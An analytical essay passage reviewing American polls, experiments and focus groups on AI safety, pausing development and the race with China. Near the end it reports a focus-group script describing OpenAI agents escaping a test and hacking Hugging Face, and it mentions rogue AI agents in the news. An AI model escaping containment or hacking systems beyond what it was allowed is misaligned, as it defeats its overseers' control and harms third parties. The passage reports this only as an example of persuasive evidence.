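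Others thought the law would do too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, and Casar responded to the essay by repeating that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. Only the first concerns China, so the other two would still count against a pause even if Beijing agreed to stop and let inspectors in. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country that mattered. If he would, then China is the reason he keeps building. Otherwise, he is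 relying mainly on his belief that Anthropic can make the technology safe, and thezvi complains that he hasn't explained why he believes it.

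## What polls find about safety and competition with China

Trump, Amodei and Casar spent the autumn of 2026 disagreeing about how much danger Americans should accept in order to stay ahead of China. By then, pollsters had been asking the public about this for three years. The results matter because politicians and companies use both the inevitability argument and the race argument to justify exposing the public to a risk, and polls help show whether the public accepts it. Polls can't show whether either argument is sound, because popularity doesn't make an argument sound and most people have no special knowledge of Chinese intentions or of the chance that an AI system escapes control.

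### What the pollsters asked

The surveys in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked people how much American leadership matters to them, which is the easiest question to ask. Respondents can answer "very important" without giving anything up, because they can say the same about safety. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, had people rate competition alongside other goals. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises the results, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives more of the ratings.

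Other pollsters asked about pace, especially in the weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes one by the London firm Public First for Politico. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the university's own poll.

Forced-choice questions make people choose between two goals when they may want both. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, reports a question from the polling firm Change Research that made people choose between stricter rules and the American lead. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which of the two was the bigger risk. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* include similar questions. The TIME article covers a survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a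 group that campaigns for caution. The survey in Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is unusual because it also covers whether people expect advanced AI to arrive.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance of leading** | | | |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be "the world's leader" in developing AI? | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |
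| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | The same for AI development and use, from 0 to 10 | 37% gave 10; 72% gave 6 or more |
| RAND, spring 2025 | The same people | How concerned would you be if China became the leader, from 0 to 10? | 38% gave 10; 72% gave 6 or more |
| **Several goals or reasons** | | | |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | 2,140 adults | How important should each goal be to the government? | Extremely or very: human control about 80%, protecting workers about the same, innovation about half, competing with China slightly fewer |
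| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Is competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI? | Good 60%, bad 17% |
| **Pace** | | | |
| AP-NORC, same survey, in Labow | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8%, about right a quarter |
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow down; very few say stop completely, and most say America must develop AI faster than China |
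| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026, in Blaze Media | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Which of four options should AI companies follow? | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| **Forced choice** | | | |
| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter regulation, even if the lead might pass to China? | A majority for stricter regulation |
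| Napolitan News Service, 9–10 March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead? | Limited regulation 43%, strict regulation 33%, not sure 23% |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | Careful about 80%, rapid about 20% |
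| AIPI, June 2024, in TIME | 1,040 voters | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be first? | Careful 75% in each party |

The polls' samples differ in quality. Pew, RAND and AP-NORC recruit their panels largely at random, and Fox News draws names at random from a national voter file. Most of the other polls rely on people who signed up to take surveys online. Weighting can make such a sample resemble the country in age, education and past votes, but it can't guarantee that people who volunteer for surveys think about AI the way other people do.

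Several sponsors, including AIPI and the Future of Life Institute, also hoped for a particular answer. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. Still, the wording of a question seems to affect the results more than who paid for the poll. Fox News has no obvious stake in AI safety, and its two polling firms, one Democratic and one Republican, found about as much support for a careful approach as AIPI did.

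### How much people want America to lead

RAND asked whether the public sees AI as a contest America must win, and called the answer "a resounding yes". RAND's 72% is much higher than Pew's 43%, but the results are closer than they look. RAND's figure includes everyone who rated leadership even slightly above the middle of the scale. Pew's figure excludes people who answered "somewhat important", and adding them raises it to 77%. Counting only the strongest answers lowers RAND's figure to 37% and Pew's to 22%, the share who called leadership extremely important (Pew Research Center, 2026). Either organisation could have accurately reported a large majority or a minority, depending on which answers it counted.

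The public cares about competition with China, which helps the race argument. Only about one in five Americans told Pew that leading in AI didn't matter much. According to Swartz, a majority of voters in March 2025 supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development.

But RAND goes too far when it says that the public appears to consider winning "a top national priority", because it didn't ask people to compare winning with other goals. AP-NORC's respondents rated six goals, and competing with China came last, according to the Los Angeles Times. Human control and protecting workers came first. The Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern when it asked about seven possible benefits of expert-level AI, which it described as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts. Competing with other countries came sixth at 60%, compared with 83% for curing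 diseases. It ranked higher as a reason to build superhuman AI, coming third of six at 59%.

Many Americans also seem to expect less harm from Chinese power than the race argument assumes. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,500 adults that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, designed in late 2025. In that survey, 62% said their own lives would not get worse if China overtook the United States in power, and only 14% expected their lives to get much worse. The question wasn't about AI, and people who expect little harm from a gradual change in world power might feel differently about a Chinese superintelligence. RAND's respondents were plainly worried about Chinese leadership in AI, but people can worry about that without picturing anything like the enslavement that Vance wondered about.

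People who worry about foreign AI aren't always confident in American AI either. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness. Nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, but only 37% thought AI would improve national security. At least about half of adults therefore expected such attacks but didn't expect AI to make the country safer.

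### Slow down, pause or stop

Most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down long before September 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 YouGov survey for AIPI in which 72% of voters wanted slower development and 8% wanted it faster. The AP-NORC survey, in which 64% said "too fast", fits that pattern. The Los Angeles Times reports that 27% in the AP-NORC survey thought the pace was about right. Labow writes "a quarter", which is probably the same figure rounded.

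The September polls were taken while rogue AI agents and Amodei's call for a slowdown were in the news, which might have inflated the numbers. Earlier polls suggest that general attitudes didn't change much. Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg, 2026) put the figure at 55% in March, after an 11-point rise in a year. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May nearly eight in ten voters already called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. An earlier Fox News survey found that six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast. None of these comparisons covers a pause, and support for one may have been more sensitive to the news.

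Estimates of how many people want to stop AI vary widely. CBS News found that very few would stop it completely, Quinnipiac found that 30% would stop powerful systems for a time, and Politico found that 48% wanted a pause. According to Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar bill in a September survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The bill would ban superintelligence, and it would halt advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules.

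Much of this variation probably comes from the options each poll offered. "Completely" sounds permanent, while Quinnipiac's "until their safety can be evaluated" implies an eventual end. Quinnipiac also let people choose slowing down. Politico asked them to choose between pausing and continuing, so some people who wanted slower progress must have picked whichever seemed closer or said they didn't know. Someone could also support the Sanders–Casar bill because of the ban, the pause or the new regulator.

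The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested how support for a ban depends on the alternative, using a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The survey also asked twice about a ban on local data centres, describing the ban in identical words. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative included safety rules. Many people who choose a ban evidently object to the lack of rules and would accept a milder option if offered one.

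### When caution might cost the lead

The 80% who chose a careful approach in the Fox News survey may not be strong evidence against the race argument, even though the question mentioned China. A question that didn't mention China got nearly the same answer. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred speed despite the mistakes. Mentioning China may have made little difference because the careful approach had no downside as Fox News described the choice, so voters could pick it and assume that America would stay ahead anyway.

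Results are closer when polls present caution as having a downside. Only 43% of Napolitan's respondents thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, and 23% weren't sure. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that Politico's respondents were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and "potentially fall behind". Change Research still found a majority for stricter rules, so its survey gives opponents of the race argument the strongest support of the three. None of the three pollsters reports a majority for prioritizing the lead over China.

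A defender of the race argument could object that all three questions presented losing the lead only as a possibility, and people may agree to risk something they wouldn't agree to give up. The questions also left unclear whether China would lead in chatbots or in superintelligence. Stricter regulation could mean only a month of testing, so voters who accept it might still oppose a long pause by America alone.

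People may also underestimate the danger from AI itself. In the Politico survey, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of respondents saw that possibility but didn't choose a pause. Some of them may believe that China would keep developing AI alone. Others may think the risk is small, or doubt that a pause would reduce it.

Wanting both a lead and restraint is consistent if America can protect its lead without hurrying. In the 2024 survey in TIME, 50% of voters wanted America to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing, while only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. In the same survey, 63% wanted to outlaw exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. In the AI Policy Institute survey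 of 2026, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats still supported export controls. Together, these preferences come close to what Amodei proposes.

### Republicans, Democrats and the young

Republicans care more than Democrats about the US leading in AI. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party, consider this extremely or very important. Democrats are more likely to want AI development to slow down. In AP-NORC's survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In Politico's survey, 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Another 40% of Trump voters wanted development to continue, slightly fewer than wanted a pause, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

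The parties differ much less about safety rules. On its main safety proposals, the AI Policy Institute found Democrats and Republicans no more than six points apart. In Napolitan's survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%, but if each party supplied about 370 of the 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of about seven points. Change Research found a clear party gap when it asked about regulation that might cost America its lead, though more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, it found that majorities in every party supported rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. Losing the lead to China may have sounded worse to Republicans than losing some business.

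Trump's voters share his wish to lead, but not his view that AI needs no guardrails. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reported in May that only 13% of them wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, while about three-quarters wanted strict regulations or broad principles for companies to work out. They split 42% to 42% on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. AP-NORC offered more answers, and only 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. The Fox News result therefore doesn't show how many people distrust both parties.

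Polls find that older people care more about American leadership in AI, but the results are much less consistent on how age relates to concern about AI's pace and risks. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. RAND and Carnegie also found that older people cared more about American leadership or power. AIPI found that concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over, whereas AP-NORC found more concern about the pace of AI development among people under 30 than among those 60 and over.

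### Who people think is ahead

Most Americans don't know that their country's best AI models are ahead of China's. Only 12% told Pew Research Center that America was more advanced in developing AI, while 36% said China was, 18% said the countries were about equal and 33% weren't sure. In the Carnegie survey, 63% thought China had the advantage in technology generally. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported that 15% were confident America would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

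These beliefs conflict with tests by CAISI and Epoch AI, which found Chinese models several months behind American ones. Some respondents may have been thinking of factory robots, where China is ahead. Others may have heard politicians warn that America was about to lose. Many people who gave pollsters their views on "keeping" the lead, or giving it up, didn't believe America had one.

Pew found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%) but much less likely to consider American leadership very important. Women differed from men in the same way. How much people care about leading seems to depend more on their general attitude to national power than on which country they think is ahead. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership higher, but familiarity made little difference to how much a Chinese lead worried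 them. RAND took this to mean that the worry is more about China than about AI in particular.

People outside the United States also believe that China is winning. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) describes an international survey by Public First, whose respondents saw America falling behind China. It also suggests that the American public may not be united in wanting to push ahead. Asking people in other countries who is winning doesn't show whether they think the race is worth its risks, which they would share.

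Good evidence about Chinese opinion on the trade-off is scarce. International surveys have generally found people in China more optimistic about AI than Americans are, but someone can like AI products and still want limits on superintelligence. China punishes dissent, so people there may also be reluctant to criticise national policy to a pollster. Xi Jinping doesn't have to win an election, so even a reliable poll might not help predict what China will do.

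### Expecting advanced AI and wanting it

Most Americans agree with the factual part of the inevitability argument. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 75% thought someone would develop expert-level AI, and only 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%.

Many people expected the technology without approving of it. In the same survey, 56% said developers should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI, 64% said so, including 30% who said never. Because 75% and 56% add up to 131%, at least 31% of adults must have both expected expert-level AI and wanted these limits on it. These views are compatible, and some of these people may have expected developers to prove the technology safe first, although half of all respondents expected expert-level AI to arrive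 with minimal safeguards.

People who did best on the survey's quiz about what AI can already do were the most likely to expect expert-level AI, at 86%, compared with 59% of those who did worst. They were also more likely to support strong regulation, so a poor grasp of AI doesn't explain why people expect expert-level AI but want limits on it. But 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, perhaps because they understood the technology better, or because their jobs depended on it.

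A company's promise to develop AI more carefully than its rivals can reassure only people who trust AI companies, and few Americans do. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45% had none.

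## How people respond when they hear the arguments

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which showed almost 6,200 people five quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so a fair test of those leaders' arguments has to hide who is speaking. Some respondents were part of a national sample, and the rest came from six states, five of them Republican. The institute is a think tank that has warned against federal attempts to block state AI laws.

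David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said America must "do everything we can to help our companies win", clear away red tape and become the easiest place to build AI infrastructure. In a poll of American voters, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. More agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work" (60%), with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is "against the working man" (44%), and with Sam Altman's forecast of faster scientific progress (38%). The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation had the least agreement, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

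The survey is a reasonable guide to which of these five statements voters liked best. Hiding the names stopped people from backing their own side, and randomizing the order kept any one quotation from always benefiting from its position. But the survey doesn't show what voters think of the race argument. Sacks, as quoted, never mentioned China or any other opponent, and he combined winning with deregulation and construction. Someone who wanted America to win but disliked new data centres might have disagreed with him. The Pope asked developers to be good people, which is easy to support. Many people could also accept both statements, so the 25-point gap between them doesn't mean that voters would choose moral discernment over an American lead.

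Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are "skeptical of accelerationism", the view that AI should develop as fast as possible. That overstates the Sacks result, since more people agreed with him than disagreed, and 44% did neither. They also argue that their survey wasn't biased against the industry, because several respondents complained that it was biased in the industry's favour. But people who hate AI might say that about a neutral survey, or even one biased against the industry.

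In a separate experiment, Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and AI policy of an imaginary candidate for Congress. In strongly Republican states, Republican candidates who favoured blocking state AI laws lost support, even among Republican-leaning voters. The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the quotations. But voters saw the policy without the claim that America needs it to beat China, so the experiment did not test whether hearing that claim would have changed their minds.

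### When pollsters bring up China

One way to measure the effect of the China argument is to ask people about AI before and after mentioning China. McLaughlin & Associates did this in May 2024 with 2,000 registered voters, working with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (America's New Majority Project, 2024) reports that at first, 19% wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, and 66% wanted limits.

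The pollsters then told voters that slowing down could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader in AI, and asked whether a Chinese lead or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Of the voters, 43% chose a Chinese lead and 36% chose rapid American development. The pollsters also asked how far voters trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, and 74% did not trust it at all. When the pollsters repeated their original question, support for developing AI as quickly as possible had risen to 33%, and support for limits had fallen to 50%.

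| Group | As quickly as possible, first answer | As quickly as possible, second answer | Change | A Chinese lead is the greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 19% | 33% | +14 | 43% |
| Republicans | 19% | 35% | +16 | 47% |
| Democrats | 24% | 36% | +12 | 37% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% | 30% | +16 | 49% |
| Generation X | 16% | 36% | +20 | 44% |
| Millennials | 25% | 33% | +8 | 41% |
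| Generation Z | 34% | 35% | +1 | 23% |

The youngest voters were the least worried about China and initially the most supportive of developing AI quickly, and hearing the argument about China barely changed their views. Older voters were much more cautious at first but became far more supportive of speed after hearing it. This suggests that the argument mainly persuades people who already fear China, though the poll included only a few hundred Generation Z voters.

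Even so, the China question may not have caused the whole shift. The poll had no control group of people who answered the first question twice without hearing about China in between. Some voters might have changed their answer anyway, because being asked again can seem like a hint to reconsider. Others had just said that a Chinese lead was the greater danger and may have wanted to sound consistent. The pollsters also presented the risk from China without describing what might go wrong if America hurried, whereas voters in a real campaign would hear from both sides.

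After all this prompting, voters still favored limits by 17 points. Since 43% thought a Chinese lead was the greater risk and only 33% chose the fastest possible development, at least 10% must have held the first view without choosing the second. In its summary, America's New Majority Project fairly concludes that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development remains a minority position. In 2026, Swartz likewise found that a majority of voters supported stricter rules after hearing that the rules might make America lose its lead.

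### A randomised experiment

An older survey did have a control group. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, and published it in January 2019. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults and assigned them at random to four groups of about 500. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more. Each of the other groups read a short news article:

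- One article argued that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- Another warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

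The article in favour of staying ahead and the one quoting Hawking made little difference to either answer. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment "by 27%", though GovAI doesn't explain what the percentage is a share of. The Hawking article also warned about war, so it is odd that it had so little effect. Perhaps people found Musk more convincing on the subject, or perhaps Hawking's appeal to common humanity distracted them from the danger.

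On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers, where −1 would mean that people treated the statements as opposites and 0 would mean that the answers were unrelated. Someone who wanted more military AI was therefore about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. Among people who had read the Musk article, the correlation was −0.12, which is still very weak.

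This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 14-point shift in the Gingrich360 poll, because the two studies measured different things. In the 2024 poll, voters gave their first answer before anyone had mentioned China. In the GovAI experiment, even the control group had already read about an arms race with China, so it measured only the effect of a further argument. Both results could be right if most of the shift comes from mentioning a Chinese rival and an official's reasons for staying ahead add little. Participants in the GovAI experiment also answered questions about military spending rather than about how fast companies should build advanced AI.

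With groups of 500, the survey could also easily have missed a modest effect. If the question had been a simple yes or no, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about nine percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It would probably have missed the effect of a message that moved 4% of voters, even though a shift that size would matter in a close election. The researchers did publish their analysis plan in advance (GovAI, 2019), so they couldn't pick the most striking result afterwards. But they ran the survey years before ChatGPT, when few people had used anything like it.

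A newer experiment, Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, tested how 199 Americans felt about using a technology when its owner was American, a friendly country or a competitor. For the most advanced technology, average support for encouraging its use fell from 3.5 when the owner was American to 2.6 when it was a competitor. When the owner was American, describing the technology as the most advanced rather than average made no difference. This suggests that people care who owns the technology they use, but it doesn't suggest that they want their own country to race to build it. The experiment was also a small pilot for a planned study of 2,200 people in each of the United States and China.

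Another pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, had 42 participants consider a national conflict driven by AI. Their average estimate of the chance that America and China would both pause AI development rose from 13% to 19%, and their estimate for a jointly monitored research project rose from 13% to 20%. These were forecasts, so they don't show that anyone became more supportive of a pause. With so few participants, the increases could also be due to chance.

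### Jobs, profits and the rest of the world

People may respond differently to the race argument when they also hear about workers losing their jobs to AI. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people what the government's priority should be as AI grows. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that 58% chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits, while 20% chose incentives for companies to keep innovating so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world". Trump voters also preferred helping workers, by 50% to 24%.

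But the wording made competition hard to choose. Picking it meant accepting that tech companies would "profit while eliminating jobs in the US", whereas the only stated downside of helping workers was lower profits for those companies, which many people wouldn't consider a downside. The result shows that a race that enriches companies and harms workers is unpopular, but it is weak evidence of how people feel about a race they believe would protect them from China. Blue Rose also tested more than a thousand political videos, but it measured how much they raised support for Democrats, and its findings on AI are about populist promises on jobs, not the race.

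### What people hear in the race argument

Interviews and focus groups let people explain their opinions, though they can't show how many others share them. Some people hear the race argument as an excuse. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI in her work, said in an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times that she didn't see why competition with China should stop America from being more humane about AI. She summed up the argument she rejected as "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it". She objected to treating China's AI development as a complete reason for America's, much as Glover objected to the weapons scientist's excuse.

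Other people take the argument about China as a plain fact about a rival. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt from moment to moment as they listened to scripts about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting control of chips and using them against America. Some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same.

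That is the main premise of the race argument, yet most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement would have to overcome the distrust that the Gingrich360 poll found, because people who expect China to cheat will want a way to check that it complies. Engagious gives no numbers for these opinions, and it ran the focus groups to develop messages in favour of safety rules. One of those messages called for stronger export controls on AI chips, which may have prompted some of the concern about China.

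People's views can also change when a question becomes more concrete. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) describes a poll of 1,087 adults who answered aloud. Most people who discussed AI in warfare in general terms were against it. But when the pollsters described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more people supported its use than opposed it, and they distinguished a tool that analyses information from a machine that makes decisions. A politician who says "China will use this against our soldiers" may therefore get a different response from one who says that America must lead the world in AI, though Slingshot didn't test either statement.

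The same respondents had heard that Anthropic refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Members of both parties praised the company, and some took the government's decision to blacklist Anthropic as proof that the company had been right. They apparently didn't think the refusal was pointless just because another company could do the work. But that possibility wasn't raised in the poll, and people can admire a refusal while thinking it changed nothing.

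### The suspicion of a sales pitch

People who distrust a speaker may suspect self-interest in anything the speaker says about AI, whether about China or human extinction. In another Blue Rose survey in March, 56% distrusted leaders in government and technology who said AI's economic gains would benefit everyone, and 67% distrusted their assurances that AI wouldn't cause widespread job losses. One of Slingshot's respondents, a 75-year-old woman from New Jersey, thought many companies were trying to do good but would take shortcuts on safety because "profit is their bottom line".

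*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, makes the same accusation about China specifically. It calls the Chinese threat a "performative manipulation" that executives and officials use to justify an unpopular expansion of AI. Its best example is Kevin O'Leary, a businessman and television personality who wants to build an enormous data centre in Utah over local opposition. He told a CNN panel that people who wanted China to take over American democracy should "just stop building data centers". The article also warns that such talk may encourage violence against Asian Americans, as it says Trump's language did during the pandemic.

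O'Leary has a project to defend, but the article's evidence is mostly that AI is unpopular and that its promoters would profit. Neither fact shows whether the Chinese threat is real. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, made the complaint more carefully to Transformer, calling it an open secret in Washington that people can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The same article acknowledges that some people who talk about the race sincerely believe in it, while others want contracts, looser rules or investment returns.

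Warnings that AI might kill everyone attract a similar suspicion. In *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies seeking enormous sums from investors benefit when people think their technology is powerful enough to end civilisation. If it can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he insisted that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but replies that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product.

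*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the stronger charge that companies invented the danger for profit. Dario Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told 80,000 Hours that he worried about whether a growing number of organisations would cooperate on safety. Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

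Alexander also points to people with less to gain. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or higher. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, have also warned of catastrophe. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. He left to speak about the danger, so his case still supports Alexander's point.

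This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the fear is invented. It doesn't refute Serazio, because a belief someone sincerely held in 2013 can become useful to his company in 2026. It also concerns the danger of AI rather than of China. Amodei's early record shows that he feared a race, but he would need other evidence to show that a Chinese lead is a good reason to keep building.

Warnings of catastrophe may be more convincing when they rely on an event that has already happened rather than on trust in AI executives. In Engagious's July focus groups, the script supported its warnings by citing Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, the script instead described how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings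 that had seemed like fearmongering became believable. Engagious also made other changes to the script and used separate groups, so it can't attribute the whole improvement to this change.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against safety rules, and participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy. The published findings don't mention any argument about China in that script, so its poor reception isn't evidence that people reject the race argument.

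### Hearing that AI is coming anyway

Some people take talk of unstoppable progress to mean that they have no say in it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who feared for his job, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said. "It's going to evolve." Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, also thought AI would keep advancing once someone had started it, but she had only what she called the normal concerns, and the speed "doesn't really bother" her.

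Slingshot's poll contains similar remarks. When people talked about AI replacing workers, most expressed fear and some wanted regulation, while a smaller share thought the process had already gone too far to stop. A few said, unprompted, that even the builders of AI didn't seem to feel in control. But these respondents were describing their own feelings about jobs and technology. Slingshot didn't show them a company's claim that someone else would build advanced AI if it didn't, or ask whether that made building it acceptable.

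No study seems to have tested how the public responds when a politician or an executive says that nobody can prevent advanced AI. Surveys show only that most Americans expect very capable AI and that many of them also want strict limits on it. On hearing the claim, some people might give up on regulation because they think it would be useless, while others might demand it sooner because they think little time is left. These reactions would have opposite effects in a poll.

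An experiment could test how people respond to the claim that AI is inevitable by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of it. One group would read only that advanced AI is coming whatever any company does. Another would also read that a careful company should therefore build it first, and a control group would read neither. Researchers could then ask everyone whether a company's decision to build advanced AI was justified, whether they wanted stricter rules, and whether they thought voters could affect the outcome. Asking all three would separate people whom the argument had persuaded from people who had stopped asking for rules because they thought nobody would listen.
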